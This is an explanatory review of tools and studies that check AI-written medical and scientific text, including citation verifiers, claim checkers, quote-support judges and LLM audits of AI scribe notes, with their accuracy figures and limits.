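Med-V1 suits scientific answers with citations, because the reader wants to know whether each cited paper supports the sentence attached to it. Its developers have used it to audit citations in AI answers and clinical guidelines. Its main weakness is that it checks claims only against abstracts. A side effect or a result for one group of patients may appear only in a paper's full text, and Med-V1 would probably label a claim about it "not addressed" even though the paper supports it. Med-V1 also doesn't assess study quality, so a claim backed by a tiny trial can score +2.

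MedVAL is closer to what a clinician needs when deciding which AI-written notes to read first, but its risk level doesn't measure whether the source supports each claim. The wrong date in the naproxen example would be a contradiction on Med-V1's scale, while a physician might reasonably call it low risk. Someone who reads only texts at levels 3 and 4 would then never see the error. That may be acceptable if the goal is to save time, but not if other software will later treat the date as fact.

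The full documents given to MedVAL are also fairly short. The longest inputs in its test, consultation transcripts, averaged about 1,500 tokens, or somewhat over 1,000 words, while a typical patient's notes in the VeriFact test came to more than 9,000 words. MedVAL training made Qwen3 4B worse only on the transcript task, where F1 for the risk levels fell from 0.55 to 0.49. That task had only 85 examples, so the drop could be chance, but anyone planning to check an AI scribe with MedVAL-4B should test it on their own transcripts first.

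### Small verifiers against newer large models

The medical comparisons are becoming outdated. The newest large model in the Med-V1 tests was GPT-5, and MedVAL was compared with GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash. The best comparisons with newer models use general text from LLM-AggreFact.

Do Rosario and Atef gave 495 of its claims to both Jev and GPT-6 Astra. Balanced accuracy was 73.3% for Jev and 73.8% for GPT-6 Astra, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Hobbs and Hinson, who sell a system that combines several verifiers, tested two low-cost decision models and an unnamed frontier model on 2,992 claims. The scores were also close, with 78.7% and 77.8% for the low-cost models and 79.6% for the frontier model. In both studies, though, the low-cost and expensive models made different kinds of mistakes.

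| Verifier | Unsupported claims flagged (sensitivity) | Supported claims accepted (specificity) |
|---|---|---|
| Jev | 77% | 82% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 86% | 73% |
| Decision model A | 68% | 90% |
| Decision model B | 67% | 89% |
| Unnamed frontier model | 80% | 80% |

(The specificities for Jev and GPT-6 Astra follow from other figures in the paper. The first two rows pool all the claims, while the last three average the 11 datasets, so the two sets of figures aren't directly comparable.)

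The cheaper verifiers were more lenient. Jev missed 23% of the unsupported claims, compared with 14% for GPT-6 Astra, but it raised fewer false alarms. That is an advantage when unsupported claims are rare. If 5% of claims were unsupported, about a quarter of Jev's flags would be correct, compared with about a sixth of GPT-6 Astra's. A hospital that worries mainly about missed errors should still prefer GPT-6 Astra.

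GPT-6 Astra might also have done better if it had reasoned more. The prompt asked for a one-word verdict without reasoning, and the model usually used no hidden reasoning either. A higher reasoning setting cut the misses only to 13%, but Do Rosario and Atef didn't try a prompt that encouraged reasoning.

A combined system kept Jev's verdict when its probability was decisive and sent the remaining claims to GPT-6 Astra. The combination cost $2.92 per 1,000 claims and was about as accurate as GPT-6 Astra alone, but it missed 19% of the unsupported claims. Sending the same share of claims to GPT-6 Astra at random worked just as well, so in this fairly small test, Jev's confidence was not a useful guide to which of its verdicts needed a second look.

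RAIM (2026) is more relevant to a hospital that wants to keep its data on site. It combines the verdicts of ten open models with 4 to 9 billion parameters each. According to Hobbs and Hinson, the panel scored about 2.9 points lower in balanced accuracy than a frontier model used as a judge, at about 1/64 of the price.

Long sources are likely to be a bigger problem than the choice of model. Decision model A's balanced accuracy was 80% for sources under 200 words and 75% for those of 800 words or more, though the longer sources came from a somewhat different mix of datasets. When it judged summaries of several sentences against full news articles, it flagged only 21 of the 57 unsupported summaries. Hobbs and Hinson's system, which splits each summary into parts and checks them with more than one model, flagged 33. A small verifier in a hospital would therefore probably still need VeriFact's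 splitting and search steps, so that it checks one claim against a few relevant lines instead of a whole summary against a whole record.

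## Checking scientific answers against research papers

Scientific answers usually come with references. Checking each one means finding out whether the paper exists, whether it supports the claim attached to it, and whether other studies agree. *When fluency outpaces provenance*, a paper on AI and health misinformation, points out that a list of sources at the end of an answer often shows only that the sources exist, and sometimes not even that.

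A reference can pass one of these checks and fail the next. Jin and colleagues, who built Med-V1, had GPT-4o and GPT-5 answer medical questions and cite papers by PubMed ID, the number PubMed gives each article. Every ID belonged to a real article, but Med-V1 classified the article as failing to support the claim 96.3% of the time for GPT-4o and 85.7% of the time for GPT-5. PubMed has numbered tens of millions of articles, so a made-up ID will usually match a real one.

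### Looking up a reference

Published research also contains invented references. *Hallucination Detector* (Neralla, Lee and colleagues, 2026) cites an audit of 2.5 million biomedical papers. By early 2026, one paper in 277 contained at least one invented reference, up from one in 2,828 in 2023.

Anyone can look up a single reference by hand, but reference lists are long, and references to real papers often contain small mistakes. Khajavi, Sadeghi and colleagues (2026), in *CITECHECK*, describe a program that does the work in five steps:

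1. Fixed rules split the reference into title, authors, year and identifiers. A language model takes over if the rules fail.
2. The program searches several scholarly databases in turn, then the open web.
3. It compares titles. Their similarity is 100 × (1 − d ÷ n), where d is the number of single-character edits that turn one title into the other and n is the length of the longer title. Candidates below a minimum similarity drop out.
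4. Claude Sonnet 4.6 compares the reference with the best candidate and gives a score from 0 to 10. A score of 7.25 or more means the reference is correct, and a score below 1.25 means it is invented. Anything in between counts as a real paper with some wrong details.
5. If a link or identifier in the reference leads to a real paper with a very different title, the model looks at the case again.

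The model only compares two descriptions, so the check doesn't depend on its recall of which papers exist. The last step catches references that attach a working link to an invented paper. Removing that step lowered accuracy from 88.9% to 84.9%.

Those figures come from a test on physics references. The researchers collected 982 correct references, then had GPT-4o-mini change details in 300 and turn another 326 into references to papers that don't exist. They used 190 of the 982 to choose the score thresholds and the other 792 for the test. The best competitor, Claude Sonnet 4.6 with web search and 27 worked examples, reached 83.2%.

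The program recognized invented papers very well, with an F1 of 98.3%, but its F1 was only 81.7% for real papers cited with wrong details. The scores imply that only about nine of its 88 mistakes involved the "invented" category. Nearly all the others confused correct references with slightly wrong ones. The paper doesn't report how many correct references the program rejected, but the program must rarely have called one invented.

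The invented papers may have been unusually easy to spot because GPT-4o-mini was told to combine two unrelated subfields in each title and include at least one made-up name, such as the "HelioTrace Method". A search for such a title finds no close match. An invented reference that borrows most of a real title would be harder to catch.

### Correct references that checkers reject

*CiteAudit* (Shi, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reports both kinds of mistake, and its tests included references with naturally occurring errors as well as planted ones. Under its stricter rule, a reference passes only if its title, authors, place of publication and identifier all match a record of the paper, allowing for differences in name format and for preprints that later appeared in a journal. A reference with one wrong field counts as "fake", even if the paper exists.

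Their system first searches a store of references it has already verified. If it finds nothing similar enough, it searches the web, and it checks Google Scholar and publishers' pages only if the web results are inconclusive. The store saves time but looks a little risky, because the system accepts any match with a similarity above 0.92 (the maximum is 1), and a reference with one wrong author might well score above that.

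The next table compares the system with three general models and GPTZero, a commercial detector. Planted errors appear in 2,500 of 6,086 references, and natural errors appear in 467 of 3,356 references, which the researchers collected from manuscripts and public databases.

| Checker | Planted errors: faulty references flagged | Planted errors: correct references rejected | Natural errors: faulty references flagged | Natural errors: correct references rejected |
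|---|---|---|---|---|
| CiteAudit system | 97% | 4% | 95% | 5% |
| GPT-5.2 | 91% | 0% | 78% | 48% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 99% | 94% | 75% | 26% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 75% | 14% | 75% | 14% |
| GPTZero | 72% | 17% | 72% | 47% |

Shi and colleagues argue that their planted errors closely resemble natural ones, because GPTZero caught the same share of both. But that comparison leaves out the correct references, which both tools wrongly rejected far more often in the test on real manuscripts. GPT-5.2 rejected none of the correct references in the test with planted errors, but almost half of those in real manuscripts. GPTZero's false alarms nearly tripled. One likely reason is that the correct references in the planted test came from clean database entries, while those in real manuscripts have abbreviations, missing fields and odd formatting.

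The general models were also at a disadvantage. When the researchers tried the models' web versions, the models didn't reliably search even when told to. The results in the table may therefore reflect the value of looking references up more than how well these models compare them. The CiteAudit system also had an advantage, because the researchers labeled the references with the help of a web-search model and CiteAudit relies on similar evidence.

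The biomedical papers in the audit mentioned above had about 39 references each, so with a 5% false-alarm rate the system would wrongly flag about two references in a typical paper. If 1% of references were faulty, only about one flag in six would be right. An editor can check two flags in a few minutes, so this rate may be acceptable for a journal, but the system would be a poor basis for software that deletes flagged references automatically.

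How a checker combines the fields also matters. The tool that Neralla and colleagues tested adds them up:

score = 0.60 × title + 0.25 × authors + 0.15 × journal

Each part runs from 0 to 100. The tool labels a reference "verified" at 80 or above, "partial" from 60 to 79 and "likely hallucinated" below 60. The researchers gave it 100 invented references that GPTZero had found in papers accepted at NeurIPS 2025, a leading machine-learning conference. It labeled 66 likely hallucinated, 28 partial and six verified, so it caught 94% if "partial" counts as a flag and 66% if not.

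Mismatched authors exposed the invented references more often than mismatched titles did. A reference with the exact title of a real paper but none of its authors scores between 60 and 75, which the tool labels "partial". But if the tool can't extract any authors from the reference, it uses the title score in place of the author score. The same reference then scores at least 85 and passes as verified. The tool extracted no authors for 22 of the 100 references. The test included no correct references, so it didn't measure how many of those the tool would reject.

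A simpler lookup did fairly well outside medicine. Abu Ahmad, Rauscher and colleagues (2026), in *Does Finetuning with Scientific Data Increase Hallucinations?*, accept a reference if its title closely matches one in CrossRef, a registry of scholarly publications. They had a person check 115 references that two small models had written on topics from engineering to philosophy. The lookup accepted eight of 81 invented references and rejected three of 34 real ones. It ignores authors and years, so it would accept a real title with the wrong authors. It also doesn't check relevance, and ten of the real references, all in the arts and humanities, had nothing to do with the topic.

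### Whether the cited paper supports the claim

Once the lookup has found a paper, the verifier can compare it with the claim. SourceCheckup (2025) did this for the web sources that language models cite when they answer medical questions. *Verifiable by Construction* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that a model acting as judge found half or more of the answers were not fully supported by their sources. The problem persisted even when the links worked or the model searched for sources before answering. A single unsupported statement was enough for an answer to fail.

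Jin and colleagues counted individual claims. They gave 40 medical questions to GPT-4o and GPT-5 and asked for references in seven formats. Five were written-out styles, such as those medical journals use, and the other two were the PubMed ID and the DOI, a permanent identifier that publishers assign. GPT-5 extracted each claim with its reference, a PubMed tool looked for the matching article, and Med-V1 compared the claim with the article's title and abstract.

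| Reference format | References matched to an article | Matched references that did not support the claim: GPT-4o | The same: GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written out, five styles | 45% to 83% | 42.8% to 55.8% | 44.9% to 53.0% |
| DOI | Few | Over 80% | 47.5% |
| PubMed ID | 100% | 96.3% | 85.7% |

In the written-out styles, then, at most about half of all references, and possibly as few as a fifth, both matched an article and supported the claim. GPT-5's references were no more reliable than GPT-4o's, but GPT-5 made many more claims. Its answers averaged 2.6 to 8.3 supported claims, depending on the format, compared with 0.2 to 3.2 for GPT-4o and 10.3 for answers by human experts.

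The matching tool adds some errors. It returns the closest article it can find, so it may match an invented reference to a similar real paper. The audit would then record an unsupported claim instead of an invented reference. The audit also counts a reference as invented if the tool finds no match, even if the paper exists outside PubMed.

### What Med-V1 found in clinical guidelines

The same researchers also ran Med-V1 on 6,152 clinical guideline articles written between 2015 and 2025. They took about 57,000 statements that each had a single reference and checked each statement against the abstract of the cited paper.

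| Med-V1's verdict | Share of guideline statements |
|---|---|
| Strong support | 24.4% |
| Partial support | 29.8% |
| Not addressed | About 41% |
| Partial contradiction | 3% |
| Strong contradiction | 2% |

When the researchers assessed GPT-4o and GPT-5, they counted anything short of partial support as a hallucination. About 46% of the guideline statements would fail that standard, which is within the range for the two models' written-out references. Many of the cited papers probably contain the supporting detail in their full text, which Med-V1 doesn't read, so the figure doesn't show that nearly half of the citations in clinical guidelines are bad.

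The comparison suggests that a large part of the models' apparent failure rate comes from checking against abstracts, so their 43% to 56% can't be taken at face value either. It doesn't show that GPT-5 cites as well as a guideline committee, because the statements differ and the guideline figure covers only references that lead to real papers.

Contradictions are a more serious matter than missing details, and Med-V1 found about 2,700 of them in the guidelines. The researchers reviewed 100, half of them partial and half strong. One version of their paper confirms 28 as real misattributions, and another confirms 32. The remaining flags had several causes:

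- The statement was too vague or badly worded to judge.
- The abstract left out details that might have supported the statement.
- Med-V1 misjudged an abstract that did support the statement.
- Some other reason applied.

More than half of the confirmed cases concerned how well a treatment works, often a percentage or a claim of statistical significance. One guideline correctly stated that enoxaparin, a drug that prevents blood clots, reduces risk, but it gave the reduction as 32%. In the cited paper, clots occurred in 2.5% of patients on the drug and 4% of those on placebo, a reduction of 37.5%.

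If the sample is typical, the guidelines contain about 800 misattributions of this kind, or roughly 1.4% of the statements checked. Seven out of ten flagged statements would not be such misattributions. That is poor precision, but an expert would only have to read the 2,700 flagged statements, and no one is likely to read all 57,000. The estimate excludes contradictions that Med-V1 missed and references unrelated to the statement, which Med-V1 marks as "not addressed".

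### Quotes that support only part of a claim

An answer is easier to check if it quotes the source. Zhang and colleagues asked 14 models to answer 222 invented clinical questions from four American guidelines on heart disease, blood pressure, cholesterol and diabetes. Each model received the relevant guideline sections and had to attach a word-for-word quote to every claim. The researchers then put each claim through three checks:

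1. Does the claim have a quote?
2. Does the quote appear in the cited section? Ordinary text matching can decide this, without a language model.
3. Does the quote support the claim? DeepSeek V4 Flash judged this from the question, the claim and the quote alone.

Most models did very well on the first two checks, with 11 of the 14 attaching a genuine quote to more than 90% of their claims. The other three were small models, such as Claude Haiku 4.5, whose quotes matched the guideline text only 69% of the time.

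The third check was much harder to pass. The judge decided whether a quote supported all of the claim, part of it or none of it, or contradicted it. The table gives shares of all the claims each model made.

| Model | At least partly supported by its quote | Fully supported by its quote | Fully supported after a search for better quotes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 98.9% | 78.3% | 92.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 98.3% | 75.6% | 92.7% |
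| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 97.4% | 72.0% | 92.3% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 97.7% | 37.1% | 85.1% |
| Kimi K3 | 97.3% | 33.1% | 88.4% |

These five models perform almost perfectly and almost identically when partial support counts, but some of them fail on most of their claims when every detail needs support.

One of Claude Opus 5's answers was only partly supported by its quote. The answer recommended telling a pregnant patient about taking 81 mg of aspirin a day, starting at 12 weeks, to lower her risk of preeclampsia (dangerously high blood pressure in pregnancy). The quote covered the aspirin, the dose and the purpose, but it didn't mention when to start. Because the rest matched, a reader who checked the quote could easily overlook the missing start time, which matters in this case.

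Of the 401 claims by Claude Opus 5 that fell short, 347 added something the quote didn't contain. In another 40, the model made a recommendation sound stronger than it was. It applied a recommendation to too many patients in nine claims and presented an association as a cause in five.

Claude Opus 5 wrote more long sentences than GPT-5.4, and long sentences are harder to support fully because they contain more details. This explains only part of the gap between the models, since Claude Opus 5 also did worse on sentences of similar length.

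The missing evidence was usually elsewhere in the guideline sections that the model had read. DeepSeek V4 Flash searched those sections and found full support for another 316 of Claude Opus 5's 658 claims. The 12-week starting point, for example, could be one sentence away from the quote. A verifier given only the quotes would flag about 63% of Claude Opus 5's claims, while one given the whole sections would flag about 15%. That 15% may be too low, because a model told to find supporting evidence may accept passages that don't fully support a claim.

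The judge seems reliable on this task. Two of the researchers labeled 70 cases without seeing its verdicts, and its agreement with them (Cohen's kappa of 0.86 and 0.81) was about as high as their agreement with each other (0.85). Two other models that judged the full set agreed with it less closely, at 0.79 and 0.65, so the exact percentages depend on the choice of judge. They also depend on the prompt, since most models did better when it explicitly required the quotes to cover every point of a claim.

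These conditions are close to ideal because GPT-4o-mini wrote the questions from the guidelines and the researchers gave every model the relevant sections. Real questions often lack such a clear source, so more of the claims in the answers might be unsupported.

### Claims without a reference

If an answer has no references, the verifier has to find the evidence itself. Researchers call this *open-domain* verification, as opposed to *closed-domain* verification, in which someone supplies the source. *Comparing Knowledge Sources for Open-Domain Scientific Claim Verification* (2024) explains the distinction.

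The SciFact dataset described earlier has only about 5,000 abstracts to search, and some systems came close to human agreement on it. *SciFact-Open* (2022) made the task more realistic by having systems check 279 claims against 500,000 abstracts, which is still a small part of PubMed.

A larger collection of papers is more likely to include the right one, but it also includes more papers that look relevant and aren't. Suppose a verifier wrongly finds support in 1% of irrelevant abstracts. If it checks a false claim against ten of them, the chance that it finds support in at least one is 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or about 10%. With 50 abstracts, the chance is about 39%. A rule that accepts a claim as soon as one paper supports it is therefore more likely to accept a false claim as the verifier reads more abstracts.

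Another way to test a checker without references is to plant errors in correct scientific text. *ReFACT* (2025) does this by negating a fact or replacing a technical term with a similar one, such as "your DNA" with "your RNA". A model must then recognize that the text contains an error, mark the incorrect words and restore the original. Testing these tasks separately is useful because a model can correctly reject a passage for a bad reason, and a rewriting step would then change words that were already correct. As with other tests that use planted errors, however, a checker can behave very differently when the errors and the surrounding text are natural, as GPT-5.2's results on references show.

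Abu Ahmad and colleagues tested two automatic checkers on paragraphs they had models write about 2,500 concepts from engineering, the life sciences, the physical sciences and mathematics, the social sciences, and the arts and humanities. Both checkers split the text into claims and look for evidence. OpenFActScore, an open version of FActScore, searched the full text of one review article about the concept, while VeriScore searched the web.

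The two checkers' scores for the same paragraphs were only weakly correlated (0.22). A single review article can easily omit a correct claim. A web search can find support for almost anything, and VeriScore's evidence included social media pages.

To see which checker was more accurate, the researchers recruited two people per field, each with at least a bachelor's degree in it, to judge a sample of 958 claims. The annotators first decided whether a claim was worth checking scientifically, then whether the evidence supported it.

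| Comparison | Same verdict | Cohen's kappa |
|---|---|---|
| The two annotators | 72% | 0.30 |
| VeriScore and the annotators | 69% | 0.27 |
| OpenFActScore and the annotators | 61% | 0.05 |

OpenFActScore agreed with people little more often than chance would predict. VeriScore agreed with the annotators almost as often as they agreed with each other, so although its agreement looks low, any checker would struggle to do much better against labels this uncertain. This result probably overstates its accuracy, though, because the annotators' main evidence was the web text that VeriScore had found.

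Agreement between annotators also varied widely by field. Kappa was 0.57 in the life sciences and 0.06 in the arts and humanities, where people often disagree about what counts as a scientific fact. A checker that works on biomedical claims may therefore be nearly impossible to validate, let alone use, in philosophy.

In this study too, models with real references didn't always make well-supported claims. Perplexity's Sonar, which searches the web before it answers, had the highest score of any model for references that exist but the lowest for claims that the review articles supported.

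Better sources might improve checking, though research papers aren't necessarily better sources than the web. Abu Ahmad and colleagues note that *Comparing Knowledge Sources* found Google results about as useful as PubMed articles for checking biomedical claims. They leave open whether this holds in other fields and call for checkers that search selected scholarly sources.

### When studies disagree

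A literature search often finds some papers that support a claim and others that contradict it. Suppose a model writes that a drug prevents migraine, and the search returns three papers. In two studies without control groups, each with about 20 patients, the patients improved. In a randomized trial of 2,000 patients, the drug did no better than placebo. A verifier like Med-V1 would judge each abstract separately and might correctly report two supporting studies and one contradicting study. A majority vote would accept the claim, although most doctors would trust the large trial.

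The mistake here comes from counting studies without weighing them, not from the individual verdicts. Med-V1 doesn't assess study quality. Jin and colleagues' prompt instructs it to answer "not addressed" if a paper's subjects or treatment differ from those in the claim. That should keep a study in mice from supporting a claim about people, but a weak study in the right patients can still count as much as a strong one.

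Abstracts often leave out details needed to judge a study, such as how many patients dropped out or whether the researchers chose the main outcome in advance. The verifier therefore needs the relevant parts of the full paper, but many papers are behind paywalls.

Publication dates also matter, because a claim can agree with every paper published before 2020 and conflict with a later trial that changed medical practice. A search that favors the most similar texts may return ten old papers and miss the later trial. VeriScore avoided this in the five-field study by using only web pages from the past year, but such a filter also removes older research that is still sound.

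When studies disagree about a claim, a single label of "supported" or "contradicted" is likely to mislead. A verifier could instead list the studies on each side with their size, design and date, and let the reader judge. The list takes longer to read than a label, but a clinician deciding whether to prescribe a migraine drug would learn much more from it.

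## How strict the standard of support should be

For answers with quotes, the error count depends heavily on whether partial support is enough. The standard is harder to choose for clinical notes because doctors expect a note to interpret what the patient said. Suppose a patient describes a burning pain that comes after meals and rises into the chest, and the note lists "postprandial pain with retrosternal radiation" and a diagnosis of acid reflux. Neither the phrase nor the diagnosis appears in the transcript, so the verifier's instructions need to specify whether they count as supported.

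### From direct statement to contradiction

In *Beyond Literal Summarization* (2026), Vachhani, Shrisvastava and colleagues rank the possible relations between a consultation and a note. They work for Augnito, which sells clinical documentation software and so benefits if notes like its own are found to have few errors. The table follows their ranking and uses mostly their examples.

| Relation | In the consultation | In the note |
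|---|---|---|
| Direct statement | The patient has a headache. | Headache |
| Paraphrase | The pain comes "after I eat". | Postprandial pain |
| Equivalent drug name | The patient takes Zestril. | Takes lisinopril (the same drug) |
| Clinical inference | The patient has burning stomach pain and takes antacids. | Likely peptic ulcer disease |
| Invention | Nobody mentions bowel cancer. | Family history of bowel cancer |
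| Contradiction | The patient drinks no alcohol. | Drinks alcohol |

Any sensible verifier should accept a paraphrase or an equivalent drug name and flag an invention or a contradiction. The disagreement is about inference.

The categories are harder to apply than they look. The paper's example of an invention is a note that lists a family history of diabetes for a patient who reported no family history, but this is really a contradiction. Inferences also vary in how much they add. A verifier that accepts a working guess, such as "likely peptic ulcer disease", may also accept the diagnosis "peptic ulcer disease".

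### The Augnito study

The researchers had a language model write notes for 100 anonymized consultations from several specialties. The notes used the common SOAP format, which has sections for the patient's account (subjective), the examination (objective), the assessment and the plan. An LLM judge then checked the notes under two sets of rules.

The literal judge had to mark a claim as hallucinated if it contained anything "not directly stated in the conversation". The inference-aware judge treated that verdict as a last resort:

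1. It searched the facts from the whole consultation for a direct mention, a synonym or a paraphrase, and accepted the claim if it found one.
2. If it found none, it accepted the claim anyway if it was a reasonable medical inference or a standard summary phrase.
3. It flagged whatever remained and gave a reason.

A claim had to fail if it included a drug or dose with no equivalent in the consultation, referred to a test nobody had mentioned, or contradicted a stated fact.

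The literal judge marked an average of 35.2% of claims as hallucinated, the inference-aware judge 9.1%, and human annotators 10.4%. Vachhani and colleagues conclude that the notes were mostly sound and that the literal judge's extra flags came from how it evaluated them.

Some of those flags were useless. The literal judge rejected "nausea without emesis" because the patient had said "vomiting", and lisinopril because the patient had used the brand name. A clinician who saw many flags like these would soon stop reading them.

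The similarity between the judge's 9.1% and the annotators' 10.4% doesn't show that they flagged the same claims, and the study doesn't report how often they did. Suppose the annotators flag 104 of 1,000 claims and the judge flags 91. With those same averages, the judge's sensitivity could be anywhere from zero, if none of its 91 claims are among the annotators' 104, to 88%, if all of them are.

The human figure is also hard to interpret, because the paper doesn't report how many annotators there were or what instructions they were given. If they were told to accept reasonable inferences, a judge with the same rule would produce a similar rate. People can also overlook errors. Fox and colleagues cite a study by another scribe company in which clinicians working unaided found errors in 6.2% of AI-written notes, while an automated reviewer found errors in 24.4% of the same notes.

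The two judges also differed in what information they could use. The inference-aware judge could consult a knowledge base of medical terms, diagnoses and drug names, and it could use facts from any section of the note's source material. A judge can recognize Zestril as lisinopril with that kind of knowledge, without applying a looser standard of support. The study therefore can't show how much of the 26-point drop came from accepting inferences.

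A literal judge can be less crude than Augnito's. Zhang and colleagues, who checked quotes from guidelines, also told their judge to use no outside knowledge and to treat the quote as the only evidence. But their judge had to decide whether the quote supported the claim, not whether they used the same words. It could read the question for context, so it didn't penalize a claim for a detail already in the question. If it couldn't choose between two verdicts, it had to pick the one less favorable to the claim.

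### What the inference-aware judge let through

The Augnito paper prints one consultation in full with its note. The patient is a man with stomach pain who has taken ibuprofen almost daily for six months. His doctor stops the ibuprofen, prescribes a drug to protect the stomach, and orders a test for bacteria that can cause ulcers.

The note lists "peptic ulcer disease" as a diagnosis, without "likely" or "possible", and the inference-aware judge accepted it. An ulcer is a reasonable suspicion, but the doctor had not yet diagnosed one. The judge also accepted a possible referral to a specialist, on the grounds that guidelines recommend it, although the doctor never mentioned a referral. It accepted "alert, in no acute distress" as a normal summary for a patient with normal vital signs, but the transcript contains no vital signs.

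Other details in the note have no clear basis in the transcript. The note gives the patient's age as 54, which nobody states, and his smoking history as 15 pack-years. One pack-year means smoking a pack a day for a year, and he said only that he had smoked for about 15 years.

Vachhani and colleagues argue that their judge still catches real fabrications, because both judges rejected two claims: a family history of colorectal cancer and an allergy to sulfonamides. Neither claim appears in the printed note, although the paper presents both as part of the same worked example, so they are weak evidence that the judge would catch the fabrications a model actually produces.

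### How the scribe audit reached one note in three

The audit by Fox and colleagues, who work at the evaluation company Composo, provides a much better test of what the instructions contribute. They reached their figure of 31.3% in three steps:

1. **Collect notes.** Three commercial scribes wrote 565 notes on the same 142 consultations. One scribe wrote two versions of each note.
2. **Search for errors.** Claude Opus 5 went through every note 12 times, looking for one particular kind of error in 11 of the passes and for anything else in the last. It proposed 13,678 possible errors and rated 5,898 of them important enough to check.
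3. **Try to refute them.** Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.5 each read the full note and transcript and tried to refute each candidate. Both upheld 423 and both rejected 4,663. GPT-5.4 decided the remaining 812 and upheld 195 of them.

This left 618 upheld findings in 177 notes. Different passes often found the same mistake, so the researchers estimate about 265 distinct errors. The models graded 476 findings as critical, meaning that the error could plausibly affect safety or what a clinician does next. In one consultation about chest pain, the patient's answer to the allergy question was inaudible, but the note recorded an aspirin allergy. Aspirin is a standard emergency treatment for a suspected heart attack, so a doctor who believed the note might withhold it.

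The 31.3% also depends on the mix of consultations and scribes. At least one error remained in 43.4% of the notes from recorded British consultations with actors as patients, but in only 13.5% of the notes from a small set of scenarios that one of the researchers wrote. The rates for the three scribes ranged from 21.3% to 42.3%. The scribes received the consultations in different ways, so the researchers advise against using these rates to rank them.

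### The same notes under a different instruction

For the controlled test, Fox and colleagues had Claude Opus 5 re-review the 1,295 candidate errors from 115 of the notes. They changed only the instruction and kept the model, notes, transcripts and settings the same.

Under the original instruction, the model had to refute a candidate error "if at all defensible" and reject it when uncertain. Paraphrases, standard abbreviations, normal documentation habits, justified clinical inferences and clinically unimportant differences did not count as errors. Under the new instruction, the model had to judge whether a reasonable reviewer would want the problem corrected before the note entered the record, even if it was minor or arguable.

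| Reviewer | Instruction | Candidates upheld | Notes with at least one error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | Refute if defensible | 9.3% | 27.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | Refute if defensible | 17.8% | 54.8% |
| Both, with GPT-5.4 breaking ties | Refute if defensible | 10.3% | 27.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Uphold if worth correcting | 79.0% | 96.5% |

Changing the instruction raised the share of upheld candidates by almost 70 percentage points. The new review upheld all 134 errors that the panel had upheld in these notes and another 889, raising the average from 1.2 to 8.9 per note.

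Fox and colleagues call the refuting instruction strict and the other lenient. By "strict" they mean that an accusation against a note is harder to accept, which makes it easier for the note to pass. Augnito's literal judge was strict about accepting the note itself, so it produced more flags. If a report describes its reviewer only as "strict", readers can't tell which meaning applies.

The two experiments also changed different things. Augnito's rules changed what counted as support. The scribe audit's instructions changed that too, along with how serious an error had to be and what the model should do when unsure, so its test can't separate the effects of those three changes. The 79.0% is not the share of claims in the notes that were wrong, because the candidates were all suspected errors already and included omissions and text in the wrong section.

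The choice of model also mattered. Given the same refuting instruction, GPT-5.5 found errors in about twice as many notes as Claude Opus 5. Adding GPT-5.5 and a tiebreaker to Claude Opus 5 barely changed the result, partly because the tiebreaker agreed with Claude Opus 5 in 531 of its 812 decisions across the whole audit. A panel of several models may give nearly the same count as one of its members, even if it looks more balanced than a single judge.

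### The errors that survive a refuting review

Fox and colleagues also compared how often the panel upheld different kinds of candidate error. The table gives some results from the full audit.

| Type of error | Candidates | Upheld |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong dose or measurement | 115 | 32.2% |
| Fabricated content | 395 | 24.6% |
| Wrong person or source | 135 | 20.7% |
| Wrong or invented timing | 366 | 10.7% |
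| Patient's account recorded as an examination | 225 | 8.0% |
| Omission | 1,284 | 6.1% |
| Text under the wrong heading | 887 | 5.2% |
| Plan or possibility recorded as done or definite | 552 | 4.5% |

A wrong dose can be confirmed by comparing two numbers, but whether a note sounds too certain is a matter of judgment, and a model told to refute anything defensible can usually find a defense. The low rates may also reflect weaker candidates, since the search was deliberately broad. But the instruction clearly affected some categories more than others. In the 115-note sample, the panel upheld 4.3% of the candidates about text under the wrong heading, compared with 88.5% upheld under the more accusing instruction.

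The last row of the table matters most for the argument about inference, because errors of this kind can be serious. One note recorded a heart tracing as done when the clinic still had to arrange it. Another listed two antibiotics as prescribed when the doctor had offered a choice between them. These examples come from two subject groups that together contain 46 of the upheld findings, and the models graded 44 of the 46 as critical.

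Clinicians judged all 13 rejected candidates in their samples to be real errors, 11 of them critical. The 13 came from a pool of 1,697 that the panel had rated as highly important. If clinicians judged even three-quarters of that pool to be real errors, the total would rise from 618 findings to about 1,900. The evidence for that estimate is weak because it comes from only 13 items and two clinicians who rarely disagreed with a flag.

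The panel had unanimously excused the four rejected candidates that went to the independent clinician, although all four notes recorded something as more certain than it was. One note recorded a rash that is a warning sign of meningitis, when the doctor had only been explaining what such a rash looks like. Another contained examination findings that the transcript did not clearly establish. In the other two, a doctor's speculation and a patient's ambiguous "yes" became a confirmed list of current medicines.

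The panel wasn't always too generous to the notes when it rejected an omission. The study's physician coauthor reviewed ten of the rejected omissions, agreed with the panel on eight and couldn't judge the other two. Clinicians also disagree with one another about such cases, so no available set of human verdicts can show which instruction gives the true error rate.

### The case for literal checking

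With a literal verifier, readers are less likely to mistake the generator's guesses for the doctor's conclusions. A reader of the ulcer note would assume that the doctor had made the diagnosis and considered a referral. Even if both are right for the patient, the note misstates what happened, as does a summary that records advice about naproxen that nobody gave.

The distinction can have legal consequences. Australia's medical device regulator, the TGA, does not treat a scribe as a medical device if the scribe only turns a conversation into a written record and adds no clinical content that the health professional didn't explicitly state. If the scribe suggests diagnoses, treatments or follow-up of its own, it is likely to be a medical device and to have to meet the rules for one. An evaluation that counts such additions as correct could hide that the product makes them.

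Guesses in a record can also affect later care. *AI in the Clinical Documentation Loop* describes an experiment that planted hedged diagnoses in hospital records. The main model repeated 24.6% of those that commonly accompany the patient's main illness and 16.1% of those that rarely do. It nearly always kept the hedge, but a clinician thought five of seven truly unsupported diagnoses that reached the summaries were likely to lead to unnecessary tests or a change in care. An inference-aware verifier might have accepted the more plausible ones when they first entered the record.

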